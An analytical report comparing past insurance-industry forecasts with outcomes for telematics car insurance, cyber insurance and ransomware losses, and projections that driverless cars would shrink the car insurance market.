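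If driving data give insurers an advantage, those that use them should do better than their rivals. Staff at the NAIC expected this in 2015, and thought late adopters might never catch up because early ones would already have taken the safest drivers. Progressive fits the prediction. It wrote about 9% of American car insurance premiums in 2013 and has since doubled its share, with a loss ratio consistently below the market's, according to PTOLEMUS's *UBI North America Study* (2025). However, Progressive was good at pricing before it had telematics, and most of its customers are not in the programme.

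GEICO was the large insurer that stayed out of telematics in 2015. It kept gaining customers for several years, so waiting did it no immediate or fatal harm. But in 2021 Ajit Jain, who runs insurance at GEICO's owner Berkshire Hathaway, told shareholders that the company had been late to appreciate telematics and was trying to catch up. Jain had little reason to admit this about his own business unless he believed it.

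Root, founded in Ohio in 2015, built its business on driving data. Applicants drove for a few weeks with its phone app running, and Root refused to insure those who scored worst. Investors valued it at about $6.7 billion when it went public in October 2020. It lost $282 million in 2019, $363 million in 2020 and $521 million in 2021, and by the summer of 2022 its shares had lost more than 95% of their value. Root then cut its marketing and staff and raised prices, and in 2024 it made its first annual profit, $31 million.

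Metromile, a Californian insurer, charged a monthly base rate plus a few cents per mile. Its merger with a listed shell company valued it at about $1.3 billion in early 2021. That November the insurer Lemonade agreed to buy it for shares worth around $500 million.

These results count against the idea that driving data alone would let a newcomer beat established insurers. They are weaker evidence on whether the data predict claims, because both companies spent heavily to find customers and had few past claims to learn from, and repair costs rose sharply for all insurers in 2021 and 2022. Root's recovery shows that an insurer built on phone data can make money, but prices were rising across the market at the time.

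Driving data have not replaced older rating factors such as age and driving record. Verisk, a data company, suggested in 2014 that insurers could give the best drivers 80% off and still profit, but programmes in the NAIC study mostly capped discounts at 25% to 30%. Insurers in Maryland still use the driving score as one adjustment alongside the older factors.

### Why fewer drivers joined than forecast

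Many forecasts rested on surveys that asked people whether they would accept monitoring. In a Deloitte survey of January 2014, more than a quarter of respondents said they would accept it without any minimum discount, and about as many said they would for a large enough discount. More people say they would accept monitoring than actually do. In January 2026, 60% of respondents told the telematics firm Arity that they were open to switching (Insurance Journal), but only 26% of American consumers have ever enrolled, according to EMARKETER's *Telematics Insurance 2026* (2026).

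Insurers were also slow to offer usage-based insurance. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *2016 Usage-based insurance (UBI) research results for the U.S. consumer market* (2016) found that only one customer in five had received an offer, and that half of those who received one enrolled. These figures imply take-up of 10%, close to the 8% that J.D. Power's figures imply for that year. If every customer had received an offer and accepted at the same rate, take-up would have been about 50%, but insurers probably approached the likeliest customers first. Even in 2025 only 17% of insurers offered a programme to shoppers, according to J.D. Power figures in Insurance Journal.

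An insurer with a large existing business has a reason to hold back on telematics. If it gives 15% off to a safe customer who would have stayed anyway, it loses 15% of that premium and saves nothing on claims unless the customer drives better. It gains only if the discount attracts safe drivers from rivals, or if it can charge risky ones more. The first American programmes mostly ruled out surcharges to reassure customers, so insurers could not use them to offset the cost of the discounts and devices.

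Customers often found a discount of 10% to 15% too small to justify the trouble. Greenberg had expected adoption to be "somewhat slow" because people avoid complicated decisions and stay with what they already have. This forecast is weak because it gives no date or number, but it was a better guide than the figures elsewhere in the same study. Jin and Vasserman found the same reluctance in the market, where the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade people to join.

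Some customers feared that monitoring would raise their premiums, as PropertyCasualty360 (2024) reported, and Maryland's figures show that it did for about a quarter of policies. Others did not want an insurer to know where they went. Regulation slowed adoption in a few places. California restricts the factors insurers may use, and the NAIC notes that state rules requiring insurers to state the premium upfront can obstruct some programmes, such as those that charge by the mile. Rivals also had to license Progressive's patented technology until a US patent board cancelled several of the company's patents.

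British insurers still disagree about how to use telematics, even for teenagers. The Chartered Insurance Institute opened a consultation in 2026 after an inquest criticised the lack of a uniform approach, according to Clyde & Co's *The Chartered Insurance Institute launches telematics consultation following inquest* (2026).

### Carmakers' data

Cars with built-in internet connections could remove most of these obstacles. The insurer would not have to post a device or persuade anyone to install an app, and it could see a driver's record before quoting a price. General Motors and other carmakers had begun supplying driving data to brokers, including LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which passed it to insurers.

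In March 2024 the New York Times reported that many GM owners did not know their driving data was being shared, and that some had seen their premiums rise. GM stopped the sharing within weeks. Actuarial Review's *Bumps in the Telematics Road* described the year's news as alarming for insurers that depend on customers' trust. The loss of this data came too late to explain why adoption fell short in 2020, but it removed the most promising way to catch up.

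PTOLEMUS still expects strong growth, because the cost of monitoring has become negligible. It forecasts that the number of customers will triple between 2025 and 2035, from 60 million. At a steady rate, the number would reach 100 million around 2030, ten years after the date originally forecast. PTOLEMUS has also changed its premium forecast from more than $270 billion in 2030 to more than €200 billion in 2035. The research firm Berg Insight expects slower growth, of 8.1% a year in North America and 6.2% in Europe up to 2028 (Berg Insight's *Insurance telematics policies in Europe and North America to grow steadily* (2024)). Its count of 13.8 million European policies at the end of 2024 matches the first year of that forecast (Berg Insight's *Insurance Telematics in Europe and North America*).

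Connected cars may still speed up the adoption of telematics, especially where the carmaker is also the insurer or where an insurer charges less for miles the car drives itself. But in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced an order barring GM from giving driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requiring it to get drivers' consent before collecting such data.

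## Cyber risk: market forecasts, ransomware and modelled catastrophes

Cyber insurance pays a business for losses from hacking, data theft and computer failure, including lost income, ransoms, repairs and lawsuits from people whose data leaked. Insurers have sold it since the late 1990s, but the market stayed very small until the 2010s. Unlike the driving risk that telematics helped insurers price, cyber risk was new, and criminals kept changing it after insurers had set their prices.

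Insurers and their advisers forecast the size of the cyber insurance market fairly well ten years ahead. Insurers did not allow for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, when they set prices, although wide margins absorbed much of the cost. Their largest loss estimates, for a single attack or failure that hits thousands of customers at once, remain untested because no event has caused losses close to that size.

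### Forecasts of market size

The German insurer Allianz forecast in *Businesses must prepare for new generation of cyber risks* (2015) that worldwide cyber insurance premiums would grow from $2 billion a year to more than $20 billion within a decade, or by about 26% a year. The reinsurer Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 market at nearly $15 billion, a quarter below the forecast. Actual growth was about 22% a year.

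For most of the decade, however, the market was ahead of Allianz's path, which at a steady 26% a year would have reached $10 billion in 2022. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects $16.4 billion for 2026 after growth of 5% a year since 2022, which implies that premiums were about $13.5 billion in 2022. Growth then slowed abruptly. Swiss Re expects $17.1 billion in 2027, and the research firm GlobalData expects $18.3 billion. If growth continues at the rates they forecast for 2027, the market will pass $20 billion between 2028 and 2031, three to six years later than Allianz forecast.

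Other forecasters in 2015 looked only five years ahead, to 2020. PwC expected a market of at least $7.5 billion, and ABI Research, whose telematics forecasts were several times too high, expected $10 billion. The market in 2020 was about $7 billion according to Munich Re and $8 billion according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. PwC's forecast was very close, and ABI Research's was about 25% to 40% too high.

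Munich Re's several forecasts since then have been too high, even at short range. In 2022, when prices were near their peak, it expected the market to reach $22 billion by 2025, almost 50% above the actual figure. In April 2025 it forecast $16.3 billion for that year, Insurance Journal reported, which was about 9% above its later estimate. It also expected $29 billion by 2027, according to Carrier Management. A year later it expected $28 billion by 2030.

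| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2015 | at least $7.5 billion by 2020 | $7–8 billion |
| ABI Research, 2015 | $10 billion by 2020 | $7–8 billion |
| Allianz, 2015 | over $20 billion by 2025 | nearly $15 billion |
| Munich Re, 2022 | $22 billion by 2025 | nearly $15 billion |
| Munich Re, 2025 | $16.3 billion in 2025 | nearly $15 billion |
| Munich Re, 2025 | $29 billion by 2027 | $17–18 billion (Swiss Re, GlobalData) |

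Forecasts remain optimistic. Allianz's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) projects a market of nearly $30 billion by the end of the decade. Munich Re's chief cyber underwriter, Jürgen Reinhart, told a German newspaper that the market would double every five years (Flämig, *The market will double every five years*, 2026). That would take growth of 15% a year, but at the recent rate of 5%, doubling would take fourteen years. Munich Re also describes its 2030 forecast as average growth of 15% a year from 2020, but that average includes the boom of 2021 and 2022. Reaching the forecast from 2025 would take growth of about 13% a year.

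All three companies sell or reinsure cyber cover, so they have a commercial reason to describe the market as promising. None of them lost money directly when a market forecast was too high. Swiss Re, whose forecast for 2027 is the most cautious in the group, expects its own prices to keep falling.

### Higher prices or more customers

Allianz expected data protection laws and rising awareness to bring in new customers. US figures show that much of the growth came from existing customers paying more. The table combines premiums and policy counts from the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* with loss ratios from AM Best and the broker Aon. The last column is a rough loss cost per policy, the premium per policy multiplied by the loss ratio. The table covers US-based insurers, which write most of the country's cyber insurance.

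| Year | Premium | Policies | Premium per policy | Loss ratio | Claims cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 | 45% | $305 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 | 67% | $459 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 | 67% | $863 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 | 45% | $835 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 | below 49% | no estimate |
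| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 | 49% | $794 |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | no figure | no figure | 53% | no estimate |

Between 2020 and 2022 premiums grew by 164% while the number of policies fell by 3%, so on these figures the whole increase came from a higher premium per policy. If the premium per policy had still been $685 in 2024, American insurers would have collected about $3 billion instead of $7.1 billion. The world total would then have been $4 billion lower, at about $11 billion, a little over half of what Allianz forecast.

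That calculation overstates the effect of price. More than half of American cyber policies are small additions to other business policies, and in 2024 they brought in only 4% of the premium, so the total count reveals little about the large policies that bring in most of it. Aon's figures in *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* show that the number of standalone policies grew by 32% in 2022 and their premium by 62%, so the premium per policy rose by about 23%. New policies contributed more than half of that year's premium growth. Customers also bought higher limits, which raise the premium per policy even when prices don't change. Sam Tashima, who chairs the American Academy of Actuaries' Committee on Cyber Risk, attributes the growth from 2017 to 2022 to new buyers and higher limits, and doesn't list price as a cause. The broker Marsh's index suggests that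 price also contributed, since American customers were paying 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier.

Many companies still don't buy cyber insurance. Allianz wrote in 2015 that fewer than 10% of companies did. Swiss Re now puts the share at 60% to 70% for large companies but only 10% to 20% for small and medium-sized ones. Forecasters have repeatedly assumed that small firms would soon follow large ones, much as telematics forecasters assumed that drivers would accept monitoring. Estimates of the latest growth also differ. AM Best found that US premiums were flat in 2025 once it excluded business that the insurer Beazley had moved from an offshore company, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Fitch Ratings reported growth of nearly 11% and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's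 *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026).

### Ransomware and the routine loss forecasts

American cyber insurance looked very profitable in 2017, when the loss ratio was 32.4%, according to Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*. The ratio rose to 44.9% in 2019 and jumped to 67% in 2020, as criminals moved from locking individual computers for a few hundred dollars to shutting down whole companies and demanding millions.

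Claims were barely more frequent in 2020, but they were much larger. Aon's study, covered by Carrier Management (2021), found 5.62 claims per 1,000 policies in 2020 and 5.61 the year before, so an underwriter who watched only frequency would have seen nothing wrong. Fitch figures in another Carrier Management (2021) article show the average payment on a closed standalone claim rising from $145,000 to $359,000.

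In 2015 Allianz named extortion as a future threat and expected interruption of customers' business to become a major part of cyber insurance within five to ten years. Both predictions came true on time, but they don't show whether Allianz charged for ransomware in advance. In 2020 the premium per policy rose by less than 1%, while the claims cost per policy rose by half. AM Best found that insurers had increased their cyber rates that year but that losses rose faster, and that the loss ratio worsened at 15 of the 20 largest cyber insurers (reported in Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market*, 2021). The other five may have foreseen the problem, chosen safer customers or been lucky, and their loss ratios alone don't show which.

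Insurers did have a large margin for losses they had not foreseen. From 2015 to 2019, claims on standalone policies took an average of 42% of the premium. The broker Howden, quoted by the NAIC, puts recent combined ratios (claims plus expenses as a share of premium) at about 70%. Loss ratios in the same period were between 40% and 50%, so expenses appear to take about 25%. If expenses were similar in earlier years, about a third of the premium was left over. This margin is the charge for uncertainty that Hogarth and Kunreuther found actuaries adding to unfamiliar risks. In 2020 the standalone loss ratio reached 73%, which implies a combined ratio of about 98%. By this rough estimate, the margin covered a rise in claims that nobody had priced, and the average insurer only just avoided losing money on standalone policies. However, one in twenty insurers had a loss ratio of about 138% or more.

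Insurers then raised prices quickly. Premiums per policy nearly doubled in 2021 and rose another 44% in 2022. Four fifths of the growth in those two years went to surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual or hard-to-insure risks and generally do not need state approval for their rates. Many insurers also began refusing to cover companies that lacked basic protections, such as a second login step after the password and backups that an intruder cannot reach. Some capped what they would pay towards a ransom.

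By 2022 the loss ratio was back at 45%, according to Aon's data in Ayers (2023), *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*. Higher prices explain most of the recovery, since the claims cost per policy was about 80% higher in 2022 than in 2020, even though the loss ratio had fallen by a third. The table probably exaggerates the costs of 2021 and 2022 somewhat, because a loss ratio divides claims by the premium earned during the year, which is less than the premium written when prices are rising. The claims cost per policy stopped rising after 2021, and the stricter security demands may have contributed. Average ransom payments by Aon's American clients also fell by 77% in 2024.

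Prices have since fallen. Howden measured a 22% drop from the mid-2022 peak, and Swiss Re puts the worldwide decline at about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Claims have not fallen with them. The American loss ratio rose to 49% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, exceeding 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. In Mixides (2026), *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*, AM Best analyst Christopher Graham says the earlier surge raised prices at once, whereas this time the loss ratio is climbing while prices are still declining.

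Part of the recent increase comes from third-party claims, made by people or companies that a policyholder has harmed, for example by losing their data. These claims are up 30% and take longer to settle than ransomware claims. Cyber reserves used to cover losses that insurers would pay within a year or two. If lawsuits make up more of those reserves, chain-ladder factors from the ransomware years will understate what insurers still owe. AM Best sees signs that reserves will eventually prove too low, which insurers call adverse development.

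### NotPetya and silent cover

The most expensive cyberattack of the 2010s cost cyber insurers relatively little. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread through company networks around the world, displaying a ransom demand but scrambling data permanently. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which compiles insured losses, put the insurance industry's share at more than $3 billion and attributed about 90% of it to policies not sold as cyber insurance. Cyber policies therefore paid roughly $300 million worldwide, in the year when the American cyber loss ratio reached its low of 32.4%.

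Most of the remainder came from property policies, which traditionally cover fire and flood. This was silent cover on a large scale. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion after the attack disabled about 40,000 of its computers, under property policies that covered all risks not specifically excluded. The term "silent" fits less well for the food company Mondelez, which claimed more than $100 million from Zurich under a property policy that expressly covered damage to data and software from malicious code. Zurich had probably not expected a single piece of code to damage a whole company.

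Both companies' insurers refused to pay, citing an old exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Mondelez sued in 2018 and settled in 2022, during the trial. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, holding that the exclusion referred to traditional armed conflict. It noted that insurers had not changed the wording even though they knew governments sometimes launched cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

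This resembles the asbestos rulings of the early 1980s, in which judges had to apply old wording to a loss its drafters had not foreseen. But insurers had much better warning of cyber losses. The Bank of England's insurance regulator wrote to companies about silent cyber cover in November 2016, seven months before NotPetya. Allianz had predicted in 2015 that cyber exclusions in property and liability policies would become commonplace, and it was right about the direction, though it gave no date.

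After the NotPetya losses, Lloyd's told its syndicates in 2019 that every policy must state whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020. In 2022 it told them that standalone cyber policies issued or renewed from March 2023 must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers took about four years to close most of the gap that NotPetya exposed, compared with more than ten years for asbestos, counting from the first wave of lawsuits. Clearer wording has moved much of the risk into cyber policies, so a repeat of NotPetya would probably cost cyber insurers well over $300 million.

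### How a cyber catastrophe model works

Insurers estimate such losses with catastrophe models, which they first used for hurricanes and earthquakes. Hurricane models use the locations of buildings, but a cyber event hits companies that share a technology, so cyber models use data on which cloud provider, email system or security software each customer has. The model then runs a chain of calculations for each imagined event.

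Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, of which 3,000 depend on the same cloud provider. Each of the 3,000 loses $5,000 of income for every hour the provider is down. Their policies start paying after eight hours, a delay that insurers call a waiting period. An outage of 24 hours then costs the insurer:

3,000 customers × 16 hours × $5,000 = $240 million

A 10-hour outage costs 3,000 customers × 2 insured hours × $5,000 per hour, or $30 million. The outage is 58% shorter than one of 24 hours, but the insured loss is 88% smaller. A small error in the assumed length can therefore matter more than a large error in the number of customers affected. If 4,000 customers used the provider instead of 3,000, the loss from a 24-hour outage would rise by only a third, to $320 million.

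The modeller assigns a yearly probability to each event in a long list and simulates, say, 10,000 years. Nothing large happens in most of them. The insurer should expect to match or exceed the total loss in the 50th-worst year once in 200 years, a common standard for deciding how much capital an insurer needs. The insurer can then limit how many customers it accepts from any one provider, or buy reinsurance for losses above a chosen level.

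Modellers base hurricane probabilities on more than a century of storm records. For cyberattacks they have only a few decades of data, and attackers change their methods, so the probabilities rest mostly on judgement. More data can still improve other parts of the models. Swiss Re says its database of insured companies now represents about 70% of the world market, which helps modellers work out which companies depend on which others, but not how often a large provider will fail for three days.

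Munich Re's 2025 report, according to Insurance Journal, cited studies that estimated the industry's loss from an event with a return period of up to 200 years at $20 billion to $46 billion. That is about 1.3 to 3 times the market's 2024 premium of $15.3 billion. Insurance Business reports that separate modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re found that one malware event could cost about one year's premium.

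The nine years since NotPetya are too few to test such estimates. A few companies would bear most of the cost of an error. Insurers passed 50% to 65% of worldwide cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, according to the NAIC, and the five largest cyber reinsurers take about 62% of those premiums. Some companies also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* found that cyber bonds made up only 1.3% of the catastrophe bond market in 2026. Hannover Re issued a $35 million bond covering cloud outages, but AXIS and Swiss Re did not renew theirs. S&P attributes this mainly to cheap reinsurance and adds that investors remain wary of extreme losses. The prices of these bonds could become a useful public estimate of catastrophe risk, but so few exist that the available prices depend on one or two sellers.

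### Published scenarios and real events

Lloyd's has published several cyber catastrophe scenarios with outside modellers. In the earliest, written with the University of Cambridge in 2015, an attack damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million Americans. A 2017 study with the modelling firm Cyence covered an attack on a cloud provider, and a 2018 study with AIR Worldwide covered a leading cloud provider going down for three to six days. In a 2019 scenario by Lloyd's, Cambridge and others, ransomware spreads by email to more than 600,000 businesses within a day.

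The table sets these beside two real events and shows the estimates that modellers and brokers made soon after the second one.

| Scenario or event | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid attack (2015 scenario) | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | $21–71 billion |
| Cloud provider attack (2017 scenario) | $4.6–53 billion | $0.6–8.1 billion |
| Cloud provider down 3–6 days, US (2018 scenario) | $7–15 billion | $1.5–2.8 billion |
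| Ransomware by email (2019 scenario) | $85–193 billion | $10–27 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | about $10 billion | over $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion at large US firms | $0.3–1.5 billion (estimates) |

Lloyd's did not present the scenarios as forecasts, but their ratios of insured to total loss can be checked against real events. In the grid and email scenarios, insurers paid roughly 7% to 14% of the total loss. With NotPetya they paid about 30%, because it struck large companies with generous property policies. A modeller in 2015 who correctly predicted NotPetya's $10 billion of damage and applied the scenario ratios would have expected insurers to pay about $1 billion, a third of what they did.

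The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 came closer to the cloud scenarios. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The monitoring firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. The modelling firm CyberCube put the worldwide insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter at $300 million to $1 billion.

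American loss ratios suggest that the actual loss was in the lower part of these ranges. North America accounts for about two thirds of cyber premiums, so a $1.5 billion loss would have meant about $1 billion there. That is 11% of the $9.1 billion in premiums that insurers, including foreign ones, collected in the United States in 2024. The loss ratio that year was only about four points above its 2022 level, while the number of claims from all causes rose by almost 40%. An outage costing $1 billion would be hard to reconcile with those figures unless the average cost of other claims fell sharply. Many companies also recovered before or soon after their waiting periods ended, and the ten-hour example above shows how much that saves an insurer.

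Neither CrowdStrike's error nor a run of large attacks in 2025 pushed up cyber insurance prices. An industry source quoted in S&P Global (2025) said that no loss had been serious enough to do so. Some of the worst victims had bought no cover, including Jaguar Land Rover, whose factories stopped for more than a month. The retailer Marks & Spencer expected to recover more than £100 million of its £324 million loss from insurance.

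Modellers still disagree widely about smaller events. After Microsoft 365, the company's email and office software, failed on 12–14 November 2026, CyberCube estimated that insured losses would most likely be below $100 million, with an upper bound of $350 million (Actuarial Post, *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*). Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) reported other estimates of up to $700 million. Euler ILS, which invests in insurance risks, gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion. Willard's *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (2026) reports that losses in this range would still be far too low to trigger the cyber bonds. The forecasters' upper figures differed by a factor of nearly three, although they knew which company had failed and for how long.

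### Prices after the surge in AI-found flaws

AI tools found software flaws at an unprecedented rate in 2026. By mid-November, more than 100,000 had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws also about doubled. Fitch warned in May, in comments reported in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026), that companies would probably find it hard to fix flaws as fast as others discovered them. Hughes (2026), in *Beazley warns AI sends vulnerability disclosures soaring*, reported that Beazley had the same concern in October.

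Attacks had risen sharply by then. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Chance would very rarely produce such a gap if incidents were independent, but one gang can attack dozens of companies through the same flaw, and the comparison covers only two fortnights. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters then surveyed reported a steep increase in October, and many put it between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

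Some firms saw much less. Sophos and Huntress had as many incidents as a year earlier, and Rapid7 had 41% more but no increase in severe ones. Lauren Winchester of Travelers said most ransomware gangs still got in through vulnerable remote-access software or bought stolen access cheaply (Hinton 2026, *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*). Firms that sell emergency help benefit from reports of a crisis, but Sophos and Rapid7 sell it too, so their less alarming figures are more persuasive.

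Incidents also do not always lead to payments. In the NAIC's 2024 figures, about three quarters of closed American cyber claims ended with no payment. Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) expected AI agents to raise the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term, the reverse of what happened in 2020. October's incident counts fit that forecast, but large companies' claims before October did not. Those claims had become less frequent and more expensive, according to Geller's *Large businesses' cybersecurity insurance claims are now less frequent but more expensive* (2026).

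With a loss ratio of 53% and expenses of about 25%, the average American cyber insurer could absorb a rise of roughly 40% in claims costs before losing money on underwriting. That is towards the low end of the increases in the Reuters survey. The market will stay profitable at current prices if the extra incidents are mostly minor, but many insurers will lose money if the incidents cost as much as ordinary claims and continue for a year.

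Prices had not reacted to any of this by late 2026. In the first quarter, American cyber prices were nearly flat and British prices were down 7%, according to Dyson (2026). The underwriters in that article called prices adequate, and one said that the mass claims people feared from AI agents had not really appeared. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws, had put insurers on guard, but they treated it mainly as a reason to scan their customers' systems. Swiss Re attributed the steadier American prices to pressure on profits and described AI-related claims as limited.

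Timing explains some of this. Most policies in force in October had been priced months earlier, and insurers won't know the final cost of October's attacks until 2027. The loss ratio jumped in 2020, but the steepest price increases came in late 2021. S&P expects a similar delay this time, forecasting that American rates, which have levelled off after 13 quarters of decline, could rise in the second half of 2027 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*).

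## Driverless cars: projections of a shrinking insurance market

Car insurers heard about driverless cars, which need no human ready to take over, years before those cars produced any claims, whereas cyber insurers had to price a threat that was already costing them money. Between 2012 and 2017, consultants, brokers and others, none of whom insured cars, projected that driverless cars and driver assistance would prevent so many accidents that car insurance would shrink. The American forecasts ranged from a fall of an eighth to falls of two thirds or more.

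The American car insurance market has grown rather than shrunk. Insurers earned $369.6 billion in premiums on private cars in 2025, up 5.6% from the year before, according to CollisionWeek's *Progressive Closes Gap with State Farm* (2026). Most of the forecasts have target years that are still in the future, but several also included earlier milestones, and the dates for some of those have passed.

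### Eight projections

The first projection was a 2012 scenario from the consultancy Celent, which described a decade in which four technologies made collisions rare: telematics, collision avoidance, cameras that fine drivers automatically and, to a lesser extent, "robot cars". Insurance Journal's *Future Vision* (2012) reported that in this scenario car insurance would fall from 39% of all American property and casualty premiums to 13%. Celent measured both shares against 2012 premiums, so car insurance premiums would fall by two thirds in dollars. Celent called the scenario plausible but did not predict it.

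The consultancy KPMG built an actuarial model for *Marketplace of change* (2015) and published a version with a faster timeline two years later, covered in Insurance Journal's *Auto Insurance Market to Shrink by 70% by 2050* (2017). Three more forecasts appeared in 2016, from the rating agency Moody's (reported by Carrier Management), the reinsurance broker Aon Benfield (reported by Insurance Journal, 2016), and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with the bank Morgan Stanley (summarised in Insurance Business' *The $200B global auto insurance market is at risk*). In 2017 the consultancy Accenture published a study written with Stevens Institute of Technology. The Bank of England, which supervises British insurers, surveyed insurance and technology experts for *Potential impacts of autonomous vehicles on the UK insurance sector* (Claus, Silk and Wiltshire, 2017).

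| Forecaster | Projection | Target year |
|---|---|---|
| Celent, 2012 (scenario) | US car premiums fall by two thirds | 2022 |
| KPMG, 2015 | US car losses fall by about 40%, and those on personal policies by 60% | 2040 |
| Moody's, 2016 | Most US cars are driverless; premiums fall over time | 2045 |
| Aon Benfield, 2016 | US loss costs fall by 20%, then by more than 40% | 2035, 2050 |
| BCG and Morgan Stanley, 2016 | Market shrinks by up to 40%, then by up to 70% | 2030, 2040 |
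| Accenture and Stevens, 2017 | $81 billion of new US premiums, then a fall of up to 12.5% | 2025, 2035 |
| KPMG, 2017 | US car losses fall by 71% | 2050 |
| Bank of England, 2017 | UK private car premiums fall by 21% | 2040 |

The forecasters agreed on the direction of change but not on its timing. In 2015 KPMG expected every new vehicle to be able to drive itself from 2025. Moody's expected this around 2035, and the experts in the Bank of England's survey expected, on average, that driverless cars would make up 80% of new sales in 2040. Aon Benfield assumed full adoption by 2050 after looking at how long earlier inventions took to go from first sale to 90% adoption: about 80 years for cars, 60 for air travel, 30 for mobile phones and 10 for smartphones. These times vary so widely that they could justify almost any date.

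Several forecasters also expected each accident to cost more. Aon Benfield projected that claim frequency would fall 81% and the loss cost just over 40%, which means that the average cost of a claim would roughly triple.

Some of the forecasters also sold advice. KPMG's paper ends with an offer of help, and BCG told insurers that they were "basking in a false sense of security" and should rethink every part of their operations.

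### How KPMG's model works

KPMG gave the most detail, so its model is the easiest to check. It started from American losses of about $145 billion in 2013 and projected about $85 billion in 2040. It expected accidents per vehicle to fall by 80%, to 0.009 a year, which implies 0.045 at the start. Nyce, Schneider and Loughin (2015), in *Automobile Insurance in the Era of Autonomous Vehicles*, a presentation by three of KPMG's staff, give the cost per accident as $13,600 at the start and $34,900 at the end. The loss per vehicle is then:

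2013: 0.045 × $13,600 = $612

2040: 0.009 × $34,900 = $314

The loss per vehicle falls by 49%, but total losses fall by only 41%, so the model must include about 14% more vehicles in 2040. Each vehicle also travels further. KPMG expected the distance between accidents to rise from 280,000 miles to 1.6 million, which implies 12,600 miles per vehicle in 2013 and 14,400 in 2040. Safer cars therefore have to offset more driving as well as more expensive repairs.

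KPMG then divided the losses among three kinds of insurance. Personal policies paid 87% of the total in 2013, about $125 billion, and would pay 58% in 2040, less than $50 billion. Commercial policies, which cover fleets, would grow from about $19 billion to $24 billion. Product liability insurance, which pays when a manufacturer is at fault, would grow from nothing to about $12 billion. A personal car insurer could thus lose 60% of its business while the total cost of accidents fell by 40%.

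Insurers' profits would suffer more than their sales, because many costs do not shrink with premiums. KPMG assumed that claims and commissions would fall in line with premiums, but that general expenses such as buildings and management would fall by only 25 cents for each dollar of premium lost. On those assumptions, halving premiums raises the combined ratio from 102.9% to 116.9%.

The model's dates are ambitious. KPMG expected driverless cars to become more common from about 2020 and the whole stock of vehicles to become driverless between 2025 and 2040. Americans scrap about 4.5% of their vehicles a year, so if every new vehicle from 2025 had been driverless, about two thirds of those on the road would be driverless by 2040. Even if none of them crashed, accidents would fall by about 67%, short of the 80% KPMG projected. The rest of the fall would have to come from safer ordinary cars,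 or from owners fitting the technology to old ones, which KPMG mentioned as a possibility.

### The model against the first twelve years

KPMG showed the path from 2013 to 2040 as curves, without yearly numbers. The chart's scale for total losses stops at 100% of the 2013 level, so total losses in the model evidently never rose above $145 billion. The cost per accident has to grow by 3.6% a year to reach $34,900, which would make it 52% higher by 2025. With about 6% more vehicles, accidents per vehicle would have to be about 38% lower to keep total losses at their 2013 level. That drop is consistent with the paper's only description of an intermediate year, a fictional account of 2030 in which accident frequency has fallen by over 50% in 15 years and the personal market is two thirds of its 2015 size.

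KPMG's 2017 update showed that losses were not following this path. It put current losses on personal policies at $164 billion, according to Gardner Business Media's *Self-Driving Cars May Cut U.S. Insurance Claims 90% by 2050*. If KPMG counted them the same way both times, losses had risen by 31% since 2013. KPMG responded by forecasting that driverless cars would be the norm by 2035, five years sooner than it had said 18 months earlier.

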